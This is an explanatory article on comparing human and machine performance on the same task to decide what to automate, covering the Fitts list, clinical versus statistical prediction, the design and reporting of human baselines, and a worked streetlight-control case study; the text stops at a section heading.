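# Comparing human and machine performance on the same task to decide what to automate

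## The decision and the terms used to discuss it

In a comparison of human and machine performance, people and a machine do the same task and both are scored, usually to help somebody decide who should do the work from then on. That decision has four possible outcomes: people keep the work, a machine takes it over, the two divide the cases between them, or they work on every case together, typically with the machine advising and a person deciding. "Machine" here means anything from a tally of points on a paper form to a learning algorithm, a program that derives its rules from examples.

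### Jobs, tasks and cases

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studies patients who arrive at emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A physician has to decide whether to admit each patient, and a formula called the Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine items of information to estimate whether the patient will need treatment in hospital. In this example, the *job* is everything the emergency physician does, the *task* is deciding whether to admit a patient with this kind of bleeding, and a *case* is one such patient.

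Most comparisons measure performance on one task. If a comparison found that a formula sorts patients better than physicians do, a hospital could not conclude that it needs fewer physicians, because physicians have other tasks on the same shift and the formula depends on items that clinical staff record when the patient arrives. Nor would the finding settle whom to believe about a particular patient, because a score is an average over cases. A formula that is right about 80 patients in 100 is wrong about 20, and a physician may be right about some of those. Conversely, one case in which a physician caught a dangerous error by the formula is very little evidence about overall performance on the task, unless somebody has also counted the times when the physician's corrections made things worse.

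### The three arms

A full comparison has three conditions, or arms: human-only, machine-only, and combined, in which people and the machine work on the task together. Researchers score all three against one reference standard, the answer or outcome they treat as correct. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people in the human-only arm.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy, two results the combined arm can achieve. According to an MIT Sloan article, augmentation means that the combination does better on average than people alone, and synergy means that it does better than both people alone and the machine alone. If H, M and C are the scores of the human-only, machine-only and combined arms, and higher is better, augmentation requires C > H, while synergy requires C to exceed both H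 and M.

Suppose people score 70, the machine 80 and the pair 76, which is augmentation without synergy. Whether 76 is a good result depends on which options are available. If the machine may act alone, adding a person lowers the score by four points. If the law or the public requires a person to decide, the machine cannot act alone, and the relevant comparison is with unaided people, whom the pair beats by six points.

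In this example, if the scores are percentages of correct answers and the person saw the machine's answer every time, a person who always knew when to accept it would have scored at least 80. A pair that scored 76 must therefore have rejected correct advice in at least four cases out of 100. People working with a machine can even do worse than people working alone. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

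Testing people with and without machine assistance can demonstrate augmentation, but it cannot show whether the machine would have done better alone. Testing people against the machine does not show how well they perform together. MIT Sloan reports that Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments on people alone, the machine alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

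### What counts as doing better

Six criteria recur in these comparisons: the quality of the result, the time it takes, the money it costs, the energy it consumes, its safety, and reuse, which is how well a solution made for one setting works, unchanged, in another. An option can be better on one criterion and worse on another. Even on money alone, the winner can change from one task to the next. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives an example in each direction. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But a commercial computer report on the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire, cost about $30 at the time. A clinician paid $30 an hour usually needed 10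 to 40 minutes to interpret the same answers, which cost $5 to $20, so the clinician is the cheaper choice if the two interpretations are equally good.

Safety can matter more than money. Bainbridge argues that a plant that can fail within seconds, such as a nuclear reactor, needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A slower failure may leave time for a person to work out what is wrong. Reuse also matters, because a formula tuned closely to one clinic's patients may lose accuracy at the next clinic. Grove and Meehl reply that this loss must be compared with the formula's original advantage over clinicians: a formula that starts 20% ahead and loses 10% in the move is still ahead.

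Designers also consider factors other than performance. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference work for usability specialists, lists fatigue, ethical issues and people's desire to do the work themselves among them. Performance scores will rarely capture that desire, but it may determine whether anyone uses the system.

### The Fitts list and its critics

An early and much-cited attempt at a general rule came from air-traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered four possible futures, from fully automatic control to control by people with better displays and computers. To choose among them, they listed what people and machines each did better. The list is now named after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts.

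The list had six entries for people: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from many observations to a general rule), and exercising judgment. It had five for machines: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once. The obvious way to use such a list is to divide the work into functions and assign each to whichever does it better.

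Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than that procedure implies. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and machine learning, which is induction by computer, has since made at least one entry on the human side of their list out of date. They also thought people were poor monitors of automatic equipment because they get bored when little happens, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. They noted that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand. In 1962, Fitts himself called the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

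Bainbridge turned these warnings into a systematic objection. A designer who tries to eliminate an unreliable operator automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also struggle to take over, because skill fades without practice and an operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of the plant's current state. Since takeovers happen when something unusual has gone wrong, they also require more skill than average. Automating the easy parts of the work can therefore make the hard parts harder. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in,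 may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected lists of this type outright. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, rather than replacing a person with a machine in otherwise unchanged work. They therefore considered it more pressing to ask how to make people and machines work well together.

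That is a sound warning, but designers still have to decide whether the controller or the computer assigns an altitude. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, judged that engineers had made little progress on this problem in the more than 60 years since they recognised it. The criticism also matters for measurement, because scores for people alone and the machine alone describe the task before automation. A combined arm, in which people work with the machine, can show what happens afterwards, provided that they do the work automation would leave them, and do it for long enough for boredom and loss of skill to appear.

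### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were already counting correct predictions while engineers argued from lists. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure combines the facts, so the same facts always produce the same prediction. Both methods may use the same facts, and a formula can include a clinician's ratings as inputs.

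Grove and Meehl trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Burgess, who counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count covered everyone. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, counsellors forecast students' college grades using an interview and many test results. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

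Meehl found about 20 such studies, and in each the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. Grove and Meehl later summarised 136, covering forecasts about health and human behaviour. To make the comparison fair, they excluded studies in which the two methods judged different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could decline the hard cases. They counted one method as better only when the gap was large enough to matter, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. The full report of the analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

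Formulas seldom do worse than experts, but nearly half the studies were ties, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. The formulas' record is still striking, because clinicians had all of the formula's information plus additional information in most of the studies, and the formula never had more than they did. Clinicians' experience also made little difference.

A 1970 study by Goldberg helps explain the pattern. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from MMPI profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings to imitate their judgments, then tested it against the actual diagnoses. Each equation did better than the clinician it imitated. Unlike people, an equation applies the same weights to every case.

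### Why experts kept their role

Most professionals went on deciding as before. Grove and Meehl blame poor scientific education above all, along with fear of unemployment, professional self-image, attachment to theory, a belief that formulas dehumanise patients, and a dislike of being outdone by computers. These are conjectures by two committed advocates of formulas, who do not measure how much each reason matters. Some practitioners also kept their old methods because nobody had given them a formula for their task.

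Many people said they used both methods. Grove and Meehl answer that this works only when the methods agree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or reject the applicant.

Another defence of expert judgement is that experts can recognise exceptional cases. Meehl himself supplied the standard example, in which an equation predicts an 84% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. The professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, so anyone who knows this should overrule the equation. Experts who overrule an equation often believe they have found a similar exception.

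Suppose an expert and a formula make the same 100 yes-or-no forecasts and agree on 80 of them. They score the same on those 80, and on each of the other 20 exactly one of them is right. If the formula is more accurate overall, it must have been right on more than half of the 20, say 12 to the expert's 8, so the expert's departures from the formula lowered the expert's overall accuracy.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. The 20 disagreements mix deliberate exceptions with ordinary inconsistency. Perhaps 5 were real broken-leg cases and the other 15 were inconsistency, and the expert got 4 right in each group. The total is still 8, but forbidding the exceptions would make the expert less accurate. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate exceptions from inconsistency.

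Decisions about what to automate have never depended on accuracy alone. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial part in automated systems because automating some operations would cost more than the product justified, and because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Alur and colleagues add that experts often have information the algorithm lacks. They conclude that, when deciding how far to automate a task, it is often better to test whether human judgment can still improve the best algorithm that is feasible to deploy than whether the algorithm beats people on average.

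## Giving people and machines the same task

To find out whether a machine does better than people, or whether people can still improve on the machine, researchers need scores from the same task. This is hard to arrange because people and machines work differently, in ways that can determine which scores higher. People get tired, misread instructions and bring years of unrelated experience. A machine's training data may have included the test questions, and the machine may only be able to answer in a form its designers chose.

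*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It draws on research into measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a baseline, then assesses each study using a checklist based on those recommendations. Claims of "super-human" performance are common, but the paper concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and machines reliably.

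*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of poor documentation. Some models had reportedly overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. But the papers that supplied the human scores variously left out how many people took part, how researchers recruited them, how much their scores varied and exactly what they saw on the screen. One claim that a program classified images better than people was based on a single human annotator.

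Some of these gaps are easy to close. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state the number of human participants, how they recruited them, the test conditions and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

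### Performance and competence

Good documentation lets readers see a mismatch, but they still have to judge whether it matters. To help with this, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do internally, and performance is how it behaves on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall and to lack only the motor control to act on that knowledge.

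Firestone recommends removing such obstacles in one of three ways: giving machines human limits, giving humans machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. One of his examples concerns adversarial images, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a program mistake a cat for a dog, for instance. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several image classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly called them dogs. The eye therefore accounted for part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision.

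Other differences remain after such adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance on a problem that people find trivial. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and sharper eyesight could not explain the result. Firestone concludes that these networks, which date from the late 2010s, really lacked the ability.

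Someone deciding what to automate needs to know how well people and machines will perform at work, whereas a psychologist is interested in the competence behind that performance. The test should therefore include any limits that will still apply at work. If inspectors work eight-hour shifts, their scores should include the errors they make when tired, and if the machine will receive blurred photographs, it should be tested on them. The test should remove limits that exist only because of the experiment, such as an unfamiliar keyboard or confusing instructions.

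### Choosing the cases

The choice of test cases can reverse the result of a comparison. Cowley and colleagues showed people five classes of computer-generated objects, with five examples of each, and then a single example of a sixth class. An image-recognition program learned from the same numbers of examples, and both then classified new objects. When the classes looked much alike, the program was right 79.6% of the time on the first five classes, and people 71.9%. On the sixth class, the program was right 36.7% of the time, and people 70.4%. From these figures, the program is more accurate overall on similar-looking classes only if fewer than about 19% of the cases come from the sixth class. For a decision about automation, the test cases need to have the same mix as the actual work.

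Cowley and colleagues invented the objects because people would have recognised real ones, which would have inflated the human scores. They also showed people blurred reminders of each class so that poor memory would not lower those scores. Both adjustments make sense for a study of learning from a single example, but the reminders would inflate the scores in a test of warehouse staff who have to remember the stock.

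Published test questions can favour the machine, since its training data may include the answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people on ten mental abilities, therefore recommends private test cases. Dropping cases can also bias the result. Cowley and colleagues advise screening out trials so frustrating that participants would stop trying. This protects data quality, but if such cases are common at work, the remaining trials no longer represent that work.

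### Choosing the people

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of this sample that a system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half the sample on each.

Comparing a machine with the general public is reasonable for measuring general intelligence, but a poor basis for most decisions about automation. Few members of the public could decide which patients with gastrointestinal bleeding to admit, so even a mediocre formula would rank high among them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests of mental abilities cannot replace tests of the actual workflow before deployment. When an organisation is deciding whether to automate a task, the baseline should normally come from the people who would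 otherwise do it. If a team does the work, the organisation may need to test whole teams.

Testing champions instead shows whether any person can still match the machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested several groups of people on one task in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), so their results show how much the choice of people matters. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the proposal in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

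| Persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. AI still beat them, but by little more than half its margin over random members of the public. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. If the AI systems had been six points less persuasive, they would have beaten the random group and lost to the debaters, so the study's conclusion would have depended on whom the researchers recruited.

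Of the people tested, the canvassers are the most like workers who might lose work to such a system. They had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did no better than the amateurs from the tournament. This may be partly because the amateurs had held 13 practice conversations on the same platform and the canvassers had held none. In another experiment, canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to a charity for which their firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and AI raised 21.3 pence more. Both results come from text conversations with strangers, so they are weak evidence of how canvassers would do on a doorstep.

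### Matching information and practice

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, including any worked examples. If a model gets three solved problems in its prompt and the human participants get only a sentence of explanation, the model has an advantage. A small pilot can show whether people understand the task.

Equal information is harder to define when one side is a learning algorithm. In *Human vs. supervised machine learning*, Kühl, Goutier and colleagues (2020) gave 44 people and three standard algorithms (a logistic regression, a decision tree and a small neural network) the same number of examples. Each example was a three-by-three grid of black and white squares, marked true or false according to a hidden rule. People saw five marked grids and classified five new ones, then received five more marked grids, and so on until they had seen 50.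 The researchers did little to tune the algorithms because the people had no chance to practise.

The winner depended on the rule:

- If a grid was true when it contained a black diagonal, the decision tree beat people in almost every round. The centre square is black in every such grid, which a decision tree detects easily.
- If it needed a complete black row, people were ahead throughout the first 50 examples. The algorithms had roughly caught up with people's final score once they had 55.
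- If it needed exactly five black squares, people were at least 90% accurate from 15 examples onwards. All three algorithms were still guessing after 100.
- If it had to be symmetrical, people levelled off just below 90% after 20 examples, and the algorithms stayed behind.

People and algorithms received the same number of examples, but people already knew how to count and recognise symmetry, and they saw a picture where the algorithms received a list of ones and zeros. An engineer who suspected that the number of black squares mattered could have added it as an input, which would have made the five-square rule easy for a decision tree. The researchers also reset the algorithms after every game, whereas people's scores depended on the order in which they played the games, perhaps because they learned from one game to the next.

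A test that gives people and machines the same number of labelled cases measures how efficiently each learns from them, given what each had learned before. That is useful when labelled cases are scarce or expensive, as when physicians have to label them. A company that already holds a million labelled cases has no reason to restrict the machine to 50. It should compare its trained staff with the best algorithm it can build from the full million.

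### Matching tools and time

If participants can use an AI assistant, an arm labelled "human-only" is a combined arm. One example is in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents for businesses. The builder interviews a simulated client, explores the client's data and writes an agent, for instance to check invoices or answer airline customers. The researchers then run the agent on cases the builder has not seen.

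For a human baseline, the researchers recruited two people who had not written the tasks. Both could question the same simulated client, had a soft limit of four hours per task and went through the same final scoring. They could also use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone. The human average was higher on four of the seven tasks and the model's on three, though the scores on the airline task were almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.61.

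This comparison shows roughly what a person adds to Opus 4.8. People using the assistant drew 83% of the relevant requirements out of the client, while Opus 4.8 alone got 59%, so people may help partly by asking better questions. The comparison cannot show how well people would have done without AI, or therefore whether the model would beat them. It is also an imperfect measure of what people add, because the assistant and the model working alone ran in different software, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the software around a model can change its score considerably.

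Two participants are also very few. On the task of extracting information from customer calls, one scored 0.45 and the other 0.74, while the model scored 0.64. If only one of them had taken part, the human baseline would have been either 0.19 below the model's score or 0.10 above it.

Letting people use AI is sensible if they would use it at work. The researchers then need to label the results as combined human and AI performance, and add a group that works without AI if they want to measure what the AI contributes.

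Time limits raise the same difficulty. In the persuasion experiments, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI's replies were limited to roughly human length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

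Both results are fair, but they suit different purposes. A campaign deciding whether people or AI should answer its text messages would not slow the AI down, so the 4.1-point lead is the relevant figure. The tie is more relevant to somebody who wants to know whether AI argues better, word for word. The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which suggests that much of the advantage came from how much information the AI could deliver.

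### Answer format and blind scoring

A fixed list of answers can make a machine look stranger than it is. Some image classifiers confidently identify a pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. People asked to describe the pattern wouldn't call it that, but the classifier has to pick one of its labels. People agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict when Zhou and Firestone asked them to choose between "crossword puzzle" and other labels, such as "bagel" and "starfish".

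The answer format can also favor the machine. Benchmarks for image classifiers often count an answer as correct if the right label is among the program's top few guesses. If people get only one guess, the machine has more chances to be right. Researchers should give both sides the same number of guesses and let both answer "don't know".

Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no answer key, so someone has to grade the results. Graders who know which summaries came from a machine may mark them up or down for that reason alone. They should receive the human and machine work in random order, without names and in the same layout. They may still be able to tell the two apart if one side writes five times as much as the other.

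Researchers often fail to report such details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how papers in computational linguistics describe human grading of long texts, using 20 criteria, including who the graders were and how much they agreed. Most authors reported which qualities the graders rated and how many texts they saw, but authors often left out many other parts of the design. Using a language model as the grader does not solve the problem. Srivastava and colleagues, who used one for part of their scoring, acknowledge that its judgments are noisy.

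### The reference standard

Blind grading does not help if the reference standard is wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and put them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, worse than guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

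A machine that reproduced every official answer would score 100% on these benchmarks and beat people by about 30 points, partly by repeating judgments that most people reject. Some of the disagreement may arise because participants moved sliders instead of choosing an answer. But questions of humour or morality may have no single right answer. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the machine's answers with the whole range of human ones.

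Real-world outcomes are usually a better standard than labels, but researchers have to decide when to measure them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI ahead by 1.5 points. An organisation that needs lasting changes of opinion would have much less reason to prefer AI than the immediate scores suggest.

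### When the decision hides the outcome

Sometimes a human decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, researchers can't observe whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions, because they had crime outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released.

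Suppose that 100 defendants look identical in the court's records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 of those (10%) fail to return. An algorithm that uses only the records would predict a 10% risk for all 100 and might recommend releasing everyone. But the judge may have jailed the other 40 because of something in the courtroom that the records omit. If 16 of those 40 would have failed to return, releasing everyone would lead to 22 failures instead of the predicted 10. We cannot rule this out from the data, because nobody observed what the 40 would have done. The comparison will therefore favour the algorithm if we assume that the 40 resemble the 60, and the judge if we assume that the judge was right about all of them.

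Researchers can partly solve the problem if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The researchers have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. That leaves 800 people, all with known outcomes, to compare with the 800 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 800 fail to return to court, it has chosen the additional people to jail better than the strict judge did. This method cannot test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

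The same problem affects any comparison based on records in which past decisions determined which outcomes were observed, as in lending, hiring and medical testing. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Before using such records to compare people with a machine, researchers need to ask which outcomes are missing and whose decisions caused the gaps.

### Scoring shared cases in pairs

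When people and a machine have answered the same cases and the outcomes are known, researchers should compare their answers case by case. Suppose that, out of 200 cases, both are right on 130 and both are wrong on 40. Of the other 30, only the machine is right on 20 and only people are right on 10. The machine is therefore right on 150 cases (75%) and people on 140 (70%).

Only those 30 cases distinguish the two. If the two sides were equally good, each case would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would then be about 0.10, which is the two-sided p-value of the exact McNemar test. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the machine's five-point lead could well be luck. A split of 21 to 9 would have a p-value of about 0.04, just below the threshold.

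Ignoring the pairing wastes information. If a researcher treated the two totals as results from separate sets of 200 cases, the p-value would be about 0.26, because the calculation would have to allow for the chance that one side got harder cases. More cases also help. With the same proportions over 400 cases, the split would be 40 to 20 and the p-value about 0.01.

The test allows for luck in the choice of cases but not in the choice of people. If one radiologist answers all 200 cases, a small p-value is evidence only about that radiologist, and another may be better or worse. To draw conclusions about radiologists in general, researchers need several of them and an analysis that allows for differences between people as well as between cases.

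### Outdated models

Even a well-designed comparison can go out of date quickly, mostly because machines improve. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested large language models. Where they could, they used an index of general capability to compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two models that Anthropic released in 2025. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

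The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Testing an old model does not make a finding wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. A cheap, older model may even be the right one to test if an organisation plans to use it.

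The greater problem is how authors describe their results. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, reported whether reasoning was switched on. A reader who sees that "AI" did worse than doctors may therefore be reading about a weak, two-year-old model with reasoning turned off.

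Even within a single paper, newer models can perform substantially better than older ones. The human baseline in AppSci-Bench uses Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 39.9% on the benchmark's main measure, while the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in the same software. Researchers can keep a comparison useful for longer by keeping the test cases private and saving every human answer, so they can run each new model on the same cases without recruiting the people again.

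## A full example: engineers and a learning algorithm control streetlights

In *Software Engineers vs. Machine Learning Algorithms*, Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues (2018) asked 14 software engineers and a learning algorithm to write rules for a network of streetlights to switch itself on and off. The researchers believed this was the first study to compare engineers with machine learning on a software task. They scored each design on energy use, walking time and whether a pedestrian could reach the end of a route, then tested its reuse by moving it unchanged to a second neighbourhood. The study is small and contains several mistakes, but the researchers published enough numbers for readers to check most of the conclusions.

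### The lights and the decision table

The simulated neighbourhood has 18 streetlights with 34 paths between them, and three lamps fail during the run. A pedestrian cannot move if the current position or the next one is completely dark, and walks more slowly in dim light. Safety here means only that the pedestrian has enough light to finish the route before time runs out, because the simulation does not model tripping or robbery.

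Every second, each streetlight reads four things: whether its surroundings are dark, dim or bright; whether a person is near; what radio signal it has received from neighbouring lights (0, 0.5 or 1); and whether it was listening for signals a second earlier. It then sets its lamp to off, dim or on, sends a signal, and decides whether to listen during the next second. The signals have no fixed meaning, so one designer could use 0.5 for "my lamp is broken" and another for "somebody is coming".

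Each engineer filled in a decision table. The possible readings make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, although 12 cannot occur because a light that is not listening receives nothing. For each combination, the engineer chose one of 18 responses. All the lights followed the same table, so an engineer could not write a special rule for a particular corner's light. The researchers also warned that the design might have to work elsewhere. They then translated each table into Java and ran it.

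The engineers were graduate students at two Brazilian universities, and each had at least two years' experience developing software. Eight had built at least one application for the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), and six had never built one.

### How the algorithm found its rules

The algorithm's rules came from a small neural network that Nascimento and Lucena had already designed for these lights in *Engineering Cooperative Smart Things based on Embodied Cognition* (2018). Its four inputs feed two intermediate units, which feed three outputs. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and 14 weights define the whole design.

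An evolutionary algorithm searched for good weights. It generated a pool of candidate weight sets, ran the simulation with every light using the same candidate, scored the outcome, and made the next pool from variations on the best candidates. It repeated this for about 200 generations. At first all the lamps worked, and the search settled on lights that never listened for radio signals, because using the radio consumes energy. When Nascimento and Lucena made 20% of the lamps fail, the search produced a simple code in which broken lamps sent 0.5 and a working lamp lit up if it detected a person or received that signal.

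The algorithm had more chances to learn from mistakes than the engineers did. It could try many candidates in the simulator and keep the best, while each engineer handed in a single table. Most engineers gave their own solution the highest confidence rating, although six of the 14 solutions failed, which suggests that the engineers had not seen them run. The algorithm also trained with ten walkers starting from several places, whereas the researchers showed the engineers one walker on one route. A company would let its engineers test their work, so the comparison probably understates what they could do on the job.

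### The score

Nascimento and colleagues combined the criteria in one formula, which was also the target the algorithm had trained on:

score = people finishing (%) − 0.6 × trip time (%) − 0.4 × energy (%)

Trip time is a percentage of 1.5 times the simulation's length. Energy is a percentage of what the network would use if every lamp were fully on and every transmitter active throughout. In a 12-second simulation, a walker who arrives after 9 seconds has a trip time of 9 ÷ 18 = 50%. If the lights use 20% of the maximum energy, the score is 100 − 30 − 8 = 62.

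A walker who finishes has a trip time of at most 66.7%, so a successful run scores at least 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. If a failed walk counts as lasting for the whole simulation, a failed run scores at most −40, so saving energy cannot make up for stranding the walker in that run.

Any weighted score determines how much of one criterion offsets a given amount of another. In this formula, adding a second to the only walker's trip loses as many points as running every lamp and transmitter in the neighbourhood at full power for a second. With ten walkers, as in training, delaying one of them by a second loses only a tenth as many points. In a neighbourhood with twice as many lights, a second of one person's time would be worth twice as much electricity. Few cities would choose to value pedestrians' time this way, but the trade-off isn't obvious from the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 alone.

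### The first neighbourhood and the always-off control

The researchers ran every design at night, in the late afternoon and in the morning, and averaged the three scores. They also ran a design that always keeps every light off and sends no signals.

| Design | Average score | Did the walker finish every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer 3 | 62.88 | Yes |
| Engineer 4 | 62.49 | Yes |
| Engineer 10 | 61.60 | Yes |
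| Learning algorithm | 59.53 | Yes |
| Five other engineers | 47.81 to 56.91 | Yes |
| Four other engineers | 28.62 to 30.50 | No |
| Always off | 28.33 | No |
| Two other engineers | 26.99 and 16.59 | No |

Nascimento and colleagues expected the always-off design to be the worst, but it beat two engineers. It scores above zero because the walker can manage by daylight in the morning and late afternoon, without any electricity. A score of 30 is less than two points better than having no streetlights, even though it is about half the algorithm's score. The algorithm scored 31.2 points more than the always-off design, engineer 3 scored 34.6 more, and the average engineer scored 15.6 more.

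Do-nothing controls like this one take little effort to run and show how much of a score requires no skill. If 5% of emails are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate, so 96% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. For some tasks, random behaviour is a better control. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small abstract games that come without instructions. Its designers ran random players through each game and aimed for levels that a random player would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they accepted easier introductory levels.

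The averages also hide a safety failure. A design that leaves people stuck every night still scores about 30, because the two daylight runs pull its average up. *ARC-AGI-3* prevents this by measuring efficiency only on levels a player completes and giving zero for the rest. A city could similarly reject any design that leaves a walker stuck, then compare the remaining designs on time and energy.

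The separate energy figures show a difference that is not visible in the total score: all eight of the engineers' working designs used some energy in full daylight, on lamps or radio signals, while the algorithm's design used none. Adding a simple rule to engineer 3's table that lights do nothing when it is bright would probably have increased its lead. The study had no arm that combined the two approaches, so the researchers could not measure how much this would have helped.

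### What the t-tests support

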